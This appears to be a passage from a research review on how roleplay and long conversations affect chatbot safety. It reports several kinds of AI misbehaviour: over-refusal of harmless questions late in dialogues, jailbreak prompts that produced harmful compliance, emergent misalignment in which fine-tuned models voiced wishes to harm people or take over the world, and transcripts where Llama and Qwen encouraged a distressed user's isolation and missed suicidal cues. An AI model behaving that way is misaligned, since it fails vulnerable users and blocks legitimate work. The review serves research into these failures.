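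### A hundred rounds in character

The experiment closest to long roleplay found that models became safer as the conversation went on. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven models play eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat, the computer HAL 9000 and Gaston from *Beauty and the Beast*. Each dialogue ran for more than 100 rounds, longer than 99.99 per cent of the conversations in WildChat, a large collection of real chats. The user interviewed the character about itself in half of the dialogues and asked for ordinary help, such as a recipe or a travel plan, in the rest.

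The researchers cut each dialogue at ten points, from start to end, and asked the model the same test questions after each cut. The user and the questions stayed the same and only the history differed, so they could measure the effect of length.

As the dialogues went on, the characters' style, knowledge and personality scores moved towards those of the same model without a character. This happened faster when the user wanted help with tasks. The loss of old turns can't have caused this, since the longest dialogues had between 60,000 and 110,000 tokens and every model could read at least 131,000. Larger models changed less, but the change didn't disappear.

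The safety test mixed dangerous questions with harmless ones that sound similar, such as how to kill a Python script. At the start, models playing characters answered more of the dangerous questions than models without a character. After many rounds, they refused more of them, at close to the ordinary assistant's rate. When asked how to hurt someone, one model playing Lestat answered in character at the start of the dialogue but refused outright after 102 rounds. In the interview dialogues, the models also refused more of the harmless questions.

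This makes sense if the character was the source of the danger. As the character fades, the model returns to its default persona, which has the safeguards from post-training. But the same fading could cause harm if the character definition was keeping the chat mild. For example, a companion app might use a model trained for intense romance and rely on a few lines in the system prompt to make one character a platonic friend. If those lines came to influence the model less, it would revert to romance.

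Fading also doesn't explain the case of Grok's Good Rudi, whose replies moved towards those of the adult companions, not towards a plain assistant.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues measured compliance, because every dangerous question came from the user. They didn't count harmful replies to harmless questions, such as Lestat threatening an interviewer who had asked about his favourite book. Someone could look for these in the published data, which should contain more than 22,000 replies in character, given eight characters, seven models and four dialogues for each pairing. That is enough to detect a problem that occurs once in a thousand replies, but not one that occurs once in a million. The polite interview questions are also a mild test, because a long quarrel would give the model a very different history to continue.

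### Does drift level off?

If drift kept growing, a long enough conversation would eventually go wrong however small the drift per turn. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, found that it levelled off instead. At each turn, they compared a model's probabilities for the next token with those of GPT-4.1, which served as a stable reference. They measured the distance between the two, Dₜ, with the same Kullback–Leibler divergence that developers use to limit how far training changes a model. They then fitted this equation to the change from one turn to the next:

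Dₜ₊₁ − Dₜ = a + bDₜ + noise

If b is negative, a large distance tends to shrink and a small one tends to grow, so the distance settles around −a/b. For LLaMA-3.1-8B, playing a customer in simulated conversations with a shop or an airline, that level was 20.4. When the researchers reminded the model of its goal at turns 4 and 7, the level fell to 17.6. The reminders also improved the ratings another model gave its replies.

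The conversations had only about ten turns, too few to rule out a slow rise in drift over hundreds of turns. The equation can also make drift look more stable than it is. If one measurement is unusually high by chance, the next will probably be lower, and this alone pushes b below zero. However, the raw distances also stayed within a fairly narrow band, which makes the finding more convincing.

Even if drift levels off, the risk of harmful content may stay higher than it was at the start. Suppose the risk that any one reply is harmful rises from 0.4 to 1 per cent over the first ten turns and then stops rising. The chance of at least one harmful reply in 100 turns would be about 62 per cent, compared with 33 per cent without drift. Most of that risk comes after the drift has stopped, because the remaining 90 turns all carry the higher risk.

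The effect of reminders may be the more useful finding for a company, since a companion app could insert a short note about the user's wishes every few turns. Limiting the length of each session, as Microsoft did, also works, but it would ruin a product whose users want a story to continue for months.

### What OpenAI and outside testers found

The clearest admission by a company comes from OpenAI, which wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In its example, ChatGPT correctly refers someone to a suicide hotline when they first mention suicidal intent, but after many messages gives an answer that the safeguards should have prevented.

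The company has access to far more conversations than any outside researcher, and it had little to gain from admitting this. But the post gives no figures, and in its example the user raises suicide. The post describes a chatbot that becomes more compliant, but doesn't establish whether the chatbot also becomes more likely to raise the subject itself.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) describes a test set of long conversations, based on real situations, that the company expected its models to handle badly. It estimates that OpenAI's latest models were more than 95 per cent reliable on them. Morrin and colleagues describe a graph from the same period that covers up to 40 turns of conversations in which users asked for instructions for suicide or self-harm. For the August version of GPT-5, the share of good responses fell as the number of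 earlier messages rose, while the October version stayed more stable.

The August curve is the most direct evidence of drift in a chatbot's handling of self-harm, and the October curve suggests that developers can reduce it without shortening the chats. Neither curve shows how often the chatbot fails in ordinary use, because OpenAI picked conversations that were likely to fail. The announcement is also unclear about whether the 95 per cent refers to replies or to whole conversations. If 5 per cent of replies failed independently, a user who made 40 such requests would have an 87 per cent chance of at least one bad answer, whereas if 5 per cent of conversations failed, the chance for the whole chat would be 5 per cent.

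The following May, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported further progress in long single conversations. Safe responses improved by 50 per cent in cases of suicide and self-harm, and by 16 per cent in cases of harm to others. Without the starting rates, it is hard to know how many responses were still unsafe, since an improvement of 50 per cent could mean a rise from 40 to 60 per cent or from 60 to 90.

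These tests concerned a slightly different weakness, which is failing to notice that a request that looks harmless alone is alarming in light of something the user wrote an hour earlier. A long history should help here because it contains more warning signs. OpenAI also introduced short notes, called safety summaries, that carry serious warning signs from one conversation to the next for a limited time. The notes address the loss of earlier warnings, which a cap on turns would make worse because clearing the context removes them.

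Outside testers saw a similar decline in longer chats. For Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025), researchers and Stanford psychiatrists posed as teenagers with symptoms of 13 mental health conditions. They tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI, using teen accounts where available. The chatbots usually responded well to a single explicit statement about suicide, but in longer conversations "performance degraded dramatically".

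Claude was a partial exception. It connected scattered symptoms, expressed more concern as they accumulated and resisted attempts to change the subject, but the testers still judged it unsafe for this purpose. Since the same kind of conversation made one chatbot more cautious and others less cautious, length can't be the whole explanation.

The test also varied how clearly the testers described the problem. They stated it outright in the single messages, but in the longer chats they revealed symptoms gradually and indirectly, as teenagers often do. A chatbot might miss an indirect hint in its first reply too, so the test can't isolate the effect of length. In one exchange, Meta AI recognised a possible eating disorder, then dropped the matter as soon as the tester blamed an upset stomach. That took only two or three messages, so the cause is more likely a tendency to give way when the user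 objects than the length of the chat. The test is still realistic, and its results give parents good reason to worry. In these tests, too, the simulated teenager brought up the problem.

### Long chats are also different chats

Ordinary records have the same difficulty, because people don't choose at random how long to chat. Suppose an app has 900 conversations about recipes, which end by turn 10 and have a 0.01 per cent risk per reply, and 100 dark romances, which run to turn 100 and have a 0.4 per cent risk per reply. Across all the chats, the risk per reply is about 0.05 per cent in the first ten turns and 0.4 per cent afterwards. The risk appears to rise eightfold because only the romances continue past turn 10, but no conversation has become riskier. Such differences between conversations seem to be real, since in the donated logs that Moore and colleagues studied, conversations went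 on much longer after a romantic message.

Selection can hide drift as well. If people leave at the first sign of menace, the chats that reach turn 100 will mostly be those with gentle characters or tolerant users. The average risk could then stay level or fall while the risk in every chat rises.

Comparing early and late turns of the same chat would remove some of these differences, but a story changes as it goes on. A higher rate of threats at turn 80 may reflect a plot that the user helped to write. Luz de Araujo and colleagues avoid part of this problem by placing the same message after histories of different lengths. This method works best if the added turns are uneventful, so that they lengthen the history without changing the plot.

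None of these experiments measured how often a chatbot brings harmful content into a harmless story at turn 10 compared with turn 100. They counted failures such as losing track of a coding task or forgetting to answer in French, which make a model unreliable but don't introduce anything harmful. A long conversation could plausibly lead to an unprompted threat if the model lost an instruction that was preventing threats, or picked up a threatening tone from earlier turns.

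Several reported cases happened too early for drift over a long session to explain them, including the offer of lingerie pictures on Replika and the replies of Nowatzki's second companion. The student's session with Gemini was longer than the point at which Microsoft saw problems with Bing, but short for roleplay. Drift is a more plausible explanation for the Gavalas case, though the busiest day of that chat had hundreds of replies, so a small risk that stayed constant from reply to reply could also have produced harmful content.

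## What does playing a character do to the model?

In the hundred-round dialogues run by Luz de Araujo and colleagues, playing a character seemed to weaken a model's safeguards from the start, before the dialogue's length could have had any effect. Perhaps post-training ties the safeguards mainly to one persona, the helpful assistant, so they apply less when the model plays someone else. Researchers have tested this idea by measuring and altering what happens inside models as they write.

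### The assistant is a character too

Shanahan and colleagues proposed in 2023 that role play is a useful way to understand chatbots even outside fiction. Marks and colleagues develop the idea into what they call the persona selection model. During pretraining, a language model learns to write for many characters, including real people, invented ones and science-fiction robots. Post-training then makes one character, the helpful assistant, the default and develops its personality. On this view, a chatbot is already playing a part when a user asks it to be Tomas the innkeeper, and the request replaces one part with another.

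The earlier formula for kinds of story also works for personas. The probability of a reply is its average probability across the characters the model might be playing, weighted by how likely each character is in that chat. In an ordinary chat, post-training gives the assistant most of the weight. A character definition shifts weight to the character it describes, and other parts of the context can shift it too. If Tomas makes a threat, the model may be playing the intended Tomas, who has a temper, or the weight may have shifted to a more sinister innkeeper from a thriller.

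Some evidence for this view comes from behaviour that no developer would have reason to train. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. When researchers gave Claude Opus 4 the beginning of a sentence about its secret goal, it wrote that the goal was to make paperclips, a common goal of dangerous AIs in stories. Both responses make sense if the default persona draws on people and machines in the training text.

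Other behaviour fits the theory less well. Models have claimed that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, a mistake few plausible characters with advanced mathematical skills would make. Marks and colleagues attribute such mistakes to the limits of the "author", meaning the model, rather than to the character. That may be right, but it makes the theory harder to disprove, because almost any odd output could be explained as a badly written character. They are also unsure how complete their account is. A reader commenting on the forum copy of their post suggests that much heavier training with rewards might distort the persona instead of selecting a different one.

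### Can a character turn into its opposite?

A more dramatic theory takes its name from Waluigi, the villainous counterpart of Luigi in Nintendo's games. *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, a forum essay from 2023, proposes that training a model to have a desirable property makes it easier to get the exact opposite. It offers three arguments:

- Rules tend to appear in texts where somebody breaks them, so a rule makes a violation more likely to follow.
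- Describing a character takes a lot of information, but once the description exists, reversing it takes very little.
- Stories often pair a hero with a villain who has the opposite traits.

The essay also conjectures that the opposite character is an attractor, a state the model tends to enter and stay in. A villain can pretend to be kind, so a kind reply fits both characters, but a cruel reply fits only the villain.

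Suppose the model assigns 99 per cent probability to a sincerely gentle Tomas and 1 per cent to a Tomas who is pretending. The sincere one makes a threat once in a million replies and the pretender once in a hundred. The argument works so far, because a single threat raises the pretender's probability to 99 per cent, while a single kind reply barely lowers it.

But each kind reply is evidence that Tomas is sincere, and after 500 of them the probability that he is pretending falls below 0.01 per cent. If the model predicts exactly as these figures imply, the chance of any threat in 1,000 replies is only about 1.1 per cent, because the chance that Tomas was pretending was only 1 per cent at the start. So it doesn't follow that a long enough chat will eventually turn threatening. That conclusion would need a further assumption, such as that sincere people often turn bad in the training stories,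 or that the user pushes for the change.

The essay's main evidence is a collection of chats in which Bing became rude and never turned polite again. People collected those chats because they had gone wrong, and under any theory, a rude reply left in the context makes more rudeness likely. The forum's own entry on the subject, *Waluigi Effect*, notes that the person writing the prompts commonly wants the reversal and has "egged on" the model, so in many examples the model is complying rather than initiating the change. A reply to the essay, *thoughts on the waluigi effect*, argues that the effect shouldn't occur for simple traits when the training data already contains both the trait and its opposite. Kindness seems to be such a trait.

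Later experiments mostly found characters drifting back towards the default assistant. In *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), sarcastic characters became less harmful over long chats and cold ones became more empathic. These changes don't rule out the Waluigi conjecture, because a cold character that becomes warm could be moving towards either its opposite or the default assistant. A gentle character would be a better test, because its opposite would be unlike the default assistant. Grok's Good Rudi is the closest reported case, but it slipped into the voices of other characters rather than becoming its own opposite.

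There is also a mathematical version. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, treat a model as a combination of components, each with its own probabilities for an outcome o:

P(o) = (1/Z) × Πᵢ Pᵢ(o)^βᵢ

The weights βᵢ add up to 1, and Z makes the probabilities do the same. Suppose a developer raises the weight of the kind component, H, by δ, but lets the whole model change by no more than ε. If there is only one opposed component, W, and no component on H's side loses weight, W's weight must rise by at least this much, leaving out a small error term:

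(δ‖v_H‖² − ε‖v_H‖) / |⟨v_W, v_H⟩|

The vectors v_H and v_W describe which outcomes each component favours. The vertical bars give the size of v_H, and the angle brackets measure how far the two components agree or conflict. The result is like adding a weight to one side of a scale that must hardly move, which requires putting something on the other side.

The proof therefore depends on keeping the model almost unchanged. If ε is at least δ‖v_H‖, the formula no longer implies that W gains weight. Even when W gains weight, it offsets the added kindness and doesn't take over. Lee and colleagues describe their result as a theoretical baseline and don't claim to have found a Waluigi in any real model.

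### Finding the assistant inside a model

For every token a model processes, each of its layers computes a vector, which is a long list of numbers called activations. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used activations to measure how closely a model was playing its default persona. They studied three models that anyone can download: Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

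The researchers used another language model to help draw up 275 roles, from editor and consultant to ghost and leviathan, and five system prompts for each. The models answered the same 240 questions under every prompt, giving 1,200 replies per role. One question was how the model viewed people who take credit for others' work. A judge model classified each reply as fully playing the role, partly playing it while still identifying as an AI, or not playing it. For each role, the researchers averaged the activations over all tokens in the replies that fully played it, and did the same separately for those that partly played it. They computed a vector for the default assistant the same way, using no system prompt or a neutral one such as "Respond as yourself".

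Just 4 to 19 directions, depending on the model, accounted for 70 per cent of the variation among the roles. The most important direction was very similar in all three models, with bards and ghosts towards one end and evaluators and consultants towards the other. The default assistant was almost at the consultants' end.

Lu and colleagues then defined the Assistant Axis by subtraction:

v = (average activations as the default assistant) − (average of the fully played role vectors)

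To place a reply on the axis, the researchers averaged the model's activations over the reply's tokens to get a vector h, then calculated its projection ⟨h, v⟩ onto the axis direction v. This multiplies each number in h by the matching number in v and adds up the results. The higher the value, the closer the reply is to the default assistant.

The researchers tested whether the axis affects behaviour by adding or subtracting a multiple of v while the models were writing, which is called steering. Steering away from the assistant made the models play roles more completely. When Qwen was playing an economist and had to say where it came from, it normally named the company that built it. With steering, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Stronger steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose.

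The axis seems to exist before post-training. When Lu and colleagues steered two models that had only been pretrained toward the assistant end of the axis, the models more often described themselves as therapists, consultants and other helpful people. This supports the claim by Marks and colleagues that post-training selects and refines a character the model could already write.

### Which conversations caused drift

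Lu and colleagues next followed the models through four kinds of conversation: coding, help with writing, therapy-like talks and philosophical discussions about AI. They ran 100 chats of each kind, each up to 15 turns long, with three other language models alternating as the simulated user. People read the transcripts to check that they seemed natural. The tested models had no system prompt.

The models stayed close to the assistant in coding and writing conversations but drifted well away from it in therapy-like and philosophical ones. This held for all three models, whichever model played the user.

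The researchers also found that requests for checklists, technical explanations, edits and practical instructions kept the models near the assistant persona. The models moved away from it when users pressed them to reflect on themselves, demanded that they describe their experiences, asked for a particular authorial voice, or disclosed emotional vulnerability.

The content of the user's latest message accounted for 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in where the next reply landed on the axis, but only about 10 per cent of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. A model's position therefore depended mainly on what the user had just written, rather than drifting steadily because the conversation was getting longer. However, the latest message also reflects the conversation before it.

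None of the four kinds of conversation was roleplay, so the model's stability in coding and writing tasks is little evidence of how it behaves in roleplay. Editing a scene with a vampire is a bounded task, while writing as the vampire requires a particular voice. Users of companion apps also often talk about their feelings. A long roleplay could combine both influences, the character's voice and the emotional talk, in almost every turn, and the character definition would already have moved the model away from the assistant persona before the user typed anything.

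Even the result for coding may not hold in longer sessions. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 frontier models from 10 organisations and found that some drifted substantially during long coding sessions. Their tone and the way they described themselves changed, but their answers to factual questions hardly did. Compacting the conversation to save space didn't reliably reset the persona. Inserting one short exchange of about 78 tokens largely restored it, but that doesn't show that such an exchange would stop a character from making threats.

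### Distance from the assistant and harmful replies

Roleplay requires the model to move away from the assistant, which is harmless in itself. To find out whether this movement makes harm more likely, Lu and colleagues combined the 275 roles with 10 ordinary questions to create 2,750 opening turns. They measured where the model's first reply fell on the axis, then continued each opening separately with 440 different harmful requests, for a total of more than 1.2 million second turns.

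Models that started further from the assistant gave more harmful replies. The correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52, so distance alone accounted for about 15 to 27 per cent of the variation between openings. Harmful replies very rarely followed replies that were close to the assistant.

An angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant on the axis, but the model complied with more harmful requests when playing the demon. The axis therefore measures how far a model has moved from its default persona, not whether the new persona is malicious. This suggests that an unusual character isn't necessarily dangerous in roleplay, but that the model may have less protection while playing one if the story or the user pushes it towards harm.

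As in the hundred-round dialogues, every harmful request came from the user, so the experiment measured compliance.

### Capping the drift

Lu and colleagues also tried to keep the models near the assistant with a method called activation capping. At selected layers, it applies this rule to every token:

h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Despite its name, the method sets a lower limit, the threshold τ, on the projection onto the axis. If τ is 10 and the projection is 12, the minimum is zero and nothing changes. If the projection is 6, the minimum is −4, so the rule adds 4v. Because v has length 1, this raises the projection to 10.

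The researchers tested capping with 1,100 jailbreak prompts that told the model to play someone willing to help with harmful requests. Without capping, these prompts produced harmful replies in 65.3 to 88.5 per cent of cases, depending on the model. The same requests without a jailbreak produced harmful replies in 0.5 to 4.5 per cent of cases. For Qwen and Llama, the best capping settings reduced harmful replies by nearly 60 per cent. Anthropic's summary of the work puts the reduction at roughly 50 per cent.

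Scores for following instructions, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence stayed about the same. The researchers tried many combinations of layers and thresholds and reported the best, so the results might be somewhat weaker on new prompts. A 60 per cent reduction also leaves many harmful replies when the starting rate is so high. If 80 per cent were harmful before, 32 per cent would still be harmful afterwards.

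A companion app would also need to know whether capped characters are still worth talking to, which none of the four capability tests measured. In one conversation, a capped Qwen still played a crooked information broker but steered the user towards legal alternatives. That is a good response to a jailbreak attempt, but a writer who wants a convincing crook might find it useless. A higher threshold might make all characters sound like consultants.

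The threshold may also affect normal conversation, because it was close to the assistant's average position on the axis and many ordinary replies probably fell below it. The method still changes these replies less than constant steering would.

### Transcripts that resemble companion chats

Some example conversations in *The Assistant Axis* resemble those people have on companion apps. In one, a simulated user in distress became attached to Llama. The model was cautious at first, then claimed a special relationship with the user and gradually took on the role of a romantic companion. The user later wanted to talk only to Llama and spoke of leaving the world behind. Llama endorsed the idea and didn't recognise that this was an emergency. Its replies had slowly drifted away from the assistant persona during the conversation.

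In another example, a user told Qwen they were afraid to tell anyone about a traumatic experience. Qwen presented itself as someone who would always listen, supported the user's plan to withdraw from society and promised, "I will be with you forever". It also missed a possible reference to suicide. In a third, a user came to believe they were discovering a new theory of AI consciousness, and Qwen encouraged them even after they mentioned their family was worried.

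Lu and colleagues replayed these conversations with capping and the same user messages. The capped models remained supportive but encouraged contact with other people, and Llama treated the suicidal remarks as signs of serious distress. Keeping the messages fixed makes it easier to see the effect of capping, although a real user would have responded differently to the new replies.

Nobody had told either model to play a lover or a devoted companion, so a default assistant can take on such a role without a character definition. The transcripts are therefore relevant to the Gavalas case, which began with ordinary help and allegedly came to resemble a romance. But the simulated users supplied the attachment, the isolation and the talk of leaving the world. The suicidal content in the Llama conversation belongs at step 3 of the scale, where the user sets the scene and the chatbot escalates it.

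A harmful character can fade when the user changes the subject, even though the harmful replies are still in the context. In the information broker example, which began with a jailbreak, Qwen without capping gave unethical advice at first. The user then asked several practical questions of the kind an ordinary assistant often answers, and Qwen moved back towards the assistant character. When the user next asked for help with a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the attempts.

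### When narrow training changes the whole character

*The Assistant Axis* concerns changes within a conversation. Training can also shift a model's character before the conversation starts, and a narrow set of examples may be enough. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises the original experiment, in which Betley and colleagues trained models to write computer code with security flaws. The models then gave toxic answers to general questions unrelated to code, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. Training on secure code didn't cause it, nor did training on insecure code that the user wanted for teaching.

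These are among the few experiments in which a model produces harmful content that the user didn't ask for. Some of the trained models expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world. If a companion app used a model like this, its harmful replies could look like step 1, where nothing in the context suggests such content.

Marks and colleagues explain the result by asking what sort of character would write the training examples. Someone who hides flaws in a stranger's code is more likely to be malicious than someone who writes flawed code for a class, so training on the hidden flaws makes the model's default persona more malicious in general. Similarly, they note that praising a child for bullying has a different effect from praising a child for playing a bully in a school play. This suggests that when a company trains a model on roleplay, a villain's lines may do less damage if the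 examples make clear that someone asked for a villain.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers looked for the mechanism with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many features, each of which tends to respond to a recognisable kind of text. According to Marks and colleagues, the feature with the strongest control over emergent misalignment in GPT-4o was one that OpenAI called the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the model behave worse, and weakening it made the model behave better. In the pretraining text, it responded to quotations from morally questionable characters.

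A follow-up post, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, examined the features that became weaker when the company trained GPT-4o on bad advice. The one that weakened most was normally strongest at the marker that opens the chatbot's turn, and it seemed to represent the ordinary assistant. Restoring it cut every misaligned model's misalignment score to below 1 per cent. However, OpenAI also suppressed protective features in the original model, and for many of them this did little to make it misaligned.

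This matches the difference between the angel and the demon. Losing the assistant persona removes some protection, but seriously harmful output seems to require a harmful character as well. OpenAI speculated that adopting any new persona involves suppressing the default one, but it hadn't tested this with harmless personas.

Anthropic's work on persona vectors, also from 2025, found directions in a model's activations for individual traits such as "evil" and sycophancy. According to Marks and colleagues, adding one of these vectors to the activations produces the trait, and training data, system prompts or examples in the conversation can all strengthen or weaken the same vector. The "evil" vector breaks down into features such as insults and psychological manipulation. A persona vector could therefore show whether a character far from the assistant is also becoming cruel, which the Assistant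 Axis does not show.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) independently reproduced part of OpenAI's result in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, a study of four open-weight models. Strengthening a single feature made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time, and steering could also return misaligned models almost to normal. The researchers searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This fits the idea that harmful characters come from the training text, but it doesn't prove that those documents created the features.

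The full title of *Re-Emergent Misalignment* gives a rival explanation for the behaviour, that narrow training "erodes" safety alignment, which need not involve a new character. Weakened safeguards alone wouldn't explain why features for villains become stronger, which makes the persona explanation more convincing. Both could happen at once, as OpenAI's results suggest. There is no evidence so far that emergent misalignment caused any of the harmful replies in the lawsuits.

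### What remains of the assistant during roleplay

*Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) suggests that roleplay is more complicated than a model swapping one character for another. The study compared a default assistant, four roleplay characters (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog called Poppy) and characters in stories. It mainly used Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, and checked its main findings on Llama-3.1-8B.

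All four roleplay characters retained many of the assistant's features, while characters in stories mostly lacked them. A feature that makes the model validate the user's emotions was active in at least 99.5 per cent of samples for the assistant and every roleplay character, including the dog. This could help explain why a chatbot playing a lover may still offer a crisis hotline, as Google says Gemini did in the Gavalas case. But validating a user's feelings can also do harm if the user wants to die or to hurt somebody.

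Danilov and colleagues also found features linked to what they call Immersive Simulation Mode, in which the model writes as the character rather than just describing how it would play the part. One of these features was active in all or nearly all samples for three of the roleplay characters, but in only 4.3 per cent of the default assistant's samples. That share rose to 23 per cent when the user expressed stress and to about 16 per cent when the user expressed anger. In such cases the assistant sometimes added stage directions or wrote in a theatrical style, though nobody had asked for roleplay.

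This is one of the clearest examples of a model starting to act a part without being asked. It resembles step 2 in that the user's emotion was a cue, but theatrical writing isn't necessarily harmful. Suppressing the features moved the replies back towards the assistant's usual style, which is evidence that the features contributed to the change. Gemma entered the mode immediately, whereas Llama drifted into it over several turns, so even two small models differed in whether conversation length mattered.

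### Does leaving the assistant cause the harm?

Several of these studies combine experiments with correlations. The table separates what the researchers changed from what they only observed.

| Finding | What the researchers changed | What they only observed |
|---|---|---|
| Some conversations cause drift (Lu and colleagues) | The kind of conversation | Which messages came before the drift |
| Distance from the assistant predicts harm (Lu and colleagues) | The role in the opening turn | The link between distance and later harm |
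| Capping reduces harm (Lu and colleagues) | Activations along the axis | Whether drift causes harm in real chats |
| Persona features control misalignment (OpenAI; Vetter and colleagues) | The training examples and individual features | Which web texts match the features |
| Strong emotion can trigger immersive writing (Danilov and colleagues) | The user's emotion and individual features | How often this happens with real users |

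Capping shows that moving a model along the axis can prevent harmful replies. It doesn't prove that drift caused them, because a push towards the assistant might make almost any harmful reply safer, whatever its cause. Steering the model away from the assistant is a useful check. This made jailbreaks only slightly more successful, but they already succeeded so often that there was little room for an increase.

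To test directly whether drift along the axis causes characters to introduce harmful content, researchers could take a harmless roleplay, move the model away from the assistant by as much as it naturally drifts in long chats, and count the threats or sexual advances its character introduces. If these became more common with the context unchanged, drift would be a cause. None of this work reports such a result.

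Another limitation is that Lu and colleagues tested only three open-weight models, which were far from the frontier and didn't use extended reasoning. Newer models may hold their default persona more firmly. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *The Alignment Floor* that prompts such as "be creative" had no effect on sycophancy in Claude Sonnet, but a mild instruction about style is much less demanding than playing a jealous lover for months. *CoMPASS* (2026) applies the idea of persona drift to eight frontier models in 800 simulated conversations, but it scores only what the models write, so it can't show whether they moved along an internal axis.

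Companion models may differ even more. A company that trains a model for romance may give it a default persona with few of the assistant's traits, so its normal state might already be "away from the assistant". Outsiders can't measure this without access to the model's activations.

The persona account also doesn't easily explain the student's homework session. Gemini had not been asked to play a character, and true-or-false questions are the kind of bounded task that kept other models close to the assistant persona. A malicious persona could still have appeared by chance or because of something in Gemini's training, but the visible conversation contains none of the known triggers for drift.

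## How can experiments tell the causes apart?

The cause of a harmful reply is rarely clear from the transcript. If Tomas threatens a guest who mentions the car, the threat could come from a hidden line in his definition, a stock scene from a thriller or a reward for keeping people in the chat. An experiment can separate these explanations by changing one thing and keeping the rest the same. So far, researchers have mostly tested chatbots with simulated users. Replaying recorded conversations is less common but better for finding causes.

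### Four tests with simulated users

The largest test comes from Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies AI behaviour. In August 2026 it published results from more than 50,000 conversations between 157 simulated users and 77 model variants released since May 2024. Automated judges scored the conversations for 14 behaviours that Transluce defined with more than 30 clinical experts. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2 to 36 per cent of conversations, compared with 69 to 82 per cent for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Recent models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, but they would still help with creative writing when details suggested it was about the user's own suicide.

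These simulated users came to the chat with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. They raised the harmful subject, so the test measured compliance.

SIM-VAIL, which appeared in Nature Medicine the same month, tested nine chatbots. Its preprint, *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026), describes 30 kinds of simulated user, each combining one of five vulnerabilities, such as mania, with one of six aims, such as getting permission for something risky. Every chatbot talked to every kind of user three times, in 810 conversations of up to 10 turns each. A judge model rated each turn from 1 to 10 for concerning behaviour. The ratings tended to rise as conversations went on, most steeply with users who had mania or psychosis.

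Here too the simulated users raised the subject, although their instructions told them not to ask for step-by-step help with self-harm, violence or crime. So in some of the worst replies, the chatbot probably escalated rather than simply complied. The rise over the turns is weak evidence about the effect of conversation length, because the simulated users kept pursuing their aims throughout.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest score for concerning behaviour, and it also played the users. It may be safer than the other models, or it may handle messages written in its own style unusually well. Having a second model play the users would help distinguish these explanations.

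*Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* tested Replika with nine simulated users who had conditions such as depression or an eating disorder. Across 25 scenarios and 1,674 exchanges, 15.2 per cent of Replika's replies were harmful. When the researchers repeated the test on Character.AI, 35.7 per cent of 1,586 replies were harmful. The harm depended heavily on what the user had just written. After a user announced a risky intention, 71.8 per cent of Replika's supportive replies were harmful. The lowest rates followed neutral or constructive messages.

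The researchers wrote the scenarios because risky topics "may not arise on their own" in open-ended chat. The scenarios suit a test of whether a chatbot complies, but a test of whether it initiates harmful content has to count the times a risky topic does arise on its own. The simulated users' earlier chats with Replika, about neutral subjects such as family and hobbies, would be a better place to look for unprompted content.

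The fourth test compared the ChatGPT app with the API, the connection through which software sends messages to a model. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tried 14 opening messages on GPT-4o and GPT-5, each in the app and through the API, producing 56 conversations of 20 turns. Another model, Kimi K2, played the user, and research assistants copied its messages into the app by hand.

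In the app, GPT-4o showed about three times as much negative behaviour as GPT-5. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much through the API as in the app, and it referred people to outside help 40 times as often in the app as through the API. GPT-5 behaved worse in the app than through the API, though the difference was smaller, so a fixed adjustment to API results can't predict how models behave in the app.

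The opening messages concerned conspiracy theories, delusions, mania and pseudo-science, so the simulated user again introduced the subject. One scoring category also combines compliance, where the chatbot treats a user's delusion as true, and initiation, where the chatbot introduces problematic ideas itself, in a single score.

### Why better scores may not mean fewer unprompted replies

A model can do better on any of these tests without initiating harmful content less often. For example, a developer could train it to respond well when someone mentions suicide without changing how often an innkeeper it plays threatens a guest unprompted. The same training might improve both, but only a separate test of initiation could show that.

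In a test of initiation, the simulated users would stick to harmless subjects with a range of characters, and the judges would count harmful lines. In some conversations, the user could give a small cue, such as a remark about leaving, to measure step 2 of the scale. If none of 50,000 conversations without a cue turned harmful, the true rate would probably be below 6 in 100,000. Transluce has shown that a test of this size is feasible.

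To identify the cause, researchers need to start with a conversation in which the chatbot produced harmful content and find out what would have prevented it. Measuring how often this happens, even precisely, wouldn't show why it happens.

### How replay works

Investigators can extend the earlier check for hidden instructions to every suspected cause by replaying the conversation. They rebuild the context before the first harmful line and generate many replies to measure how often the chatbot produces harmful content. Then they change one thing, generate replies again, and compare the rates. The record already contains the real user's messages, so investigators don't need to simulate a user to get the next reply.

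Investigators have to compare new replies with the regenerated baseline, not with the original reply. They chose the conversation because it went wrong, which was partly bad luck in sampling. If a context produces a threat one time in five, four out of five new replies will look like an improvement even when nothing has changed.

Deleting text also changes both the content and the length of the context. A better test of a suspicious definition is to replace it with a plain one of about the same length. Similarly, an investigator who thinks a quarrel in turn 30 caused the threat could replace the quarrel with an equally long conversation about the weather.

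Following the story for more than one reply is harder because the user's recorded messages may no longer make sense after a different reply. A simulated user would then have to write new ones.

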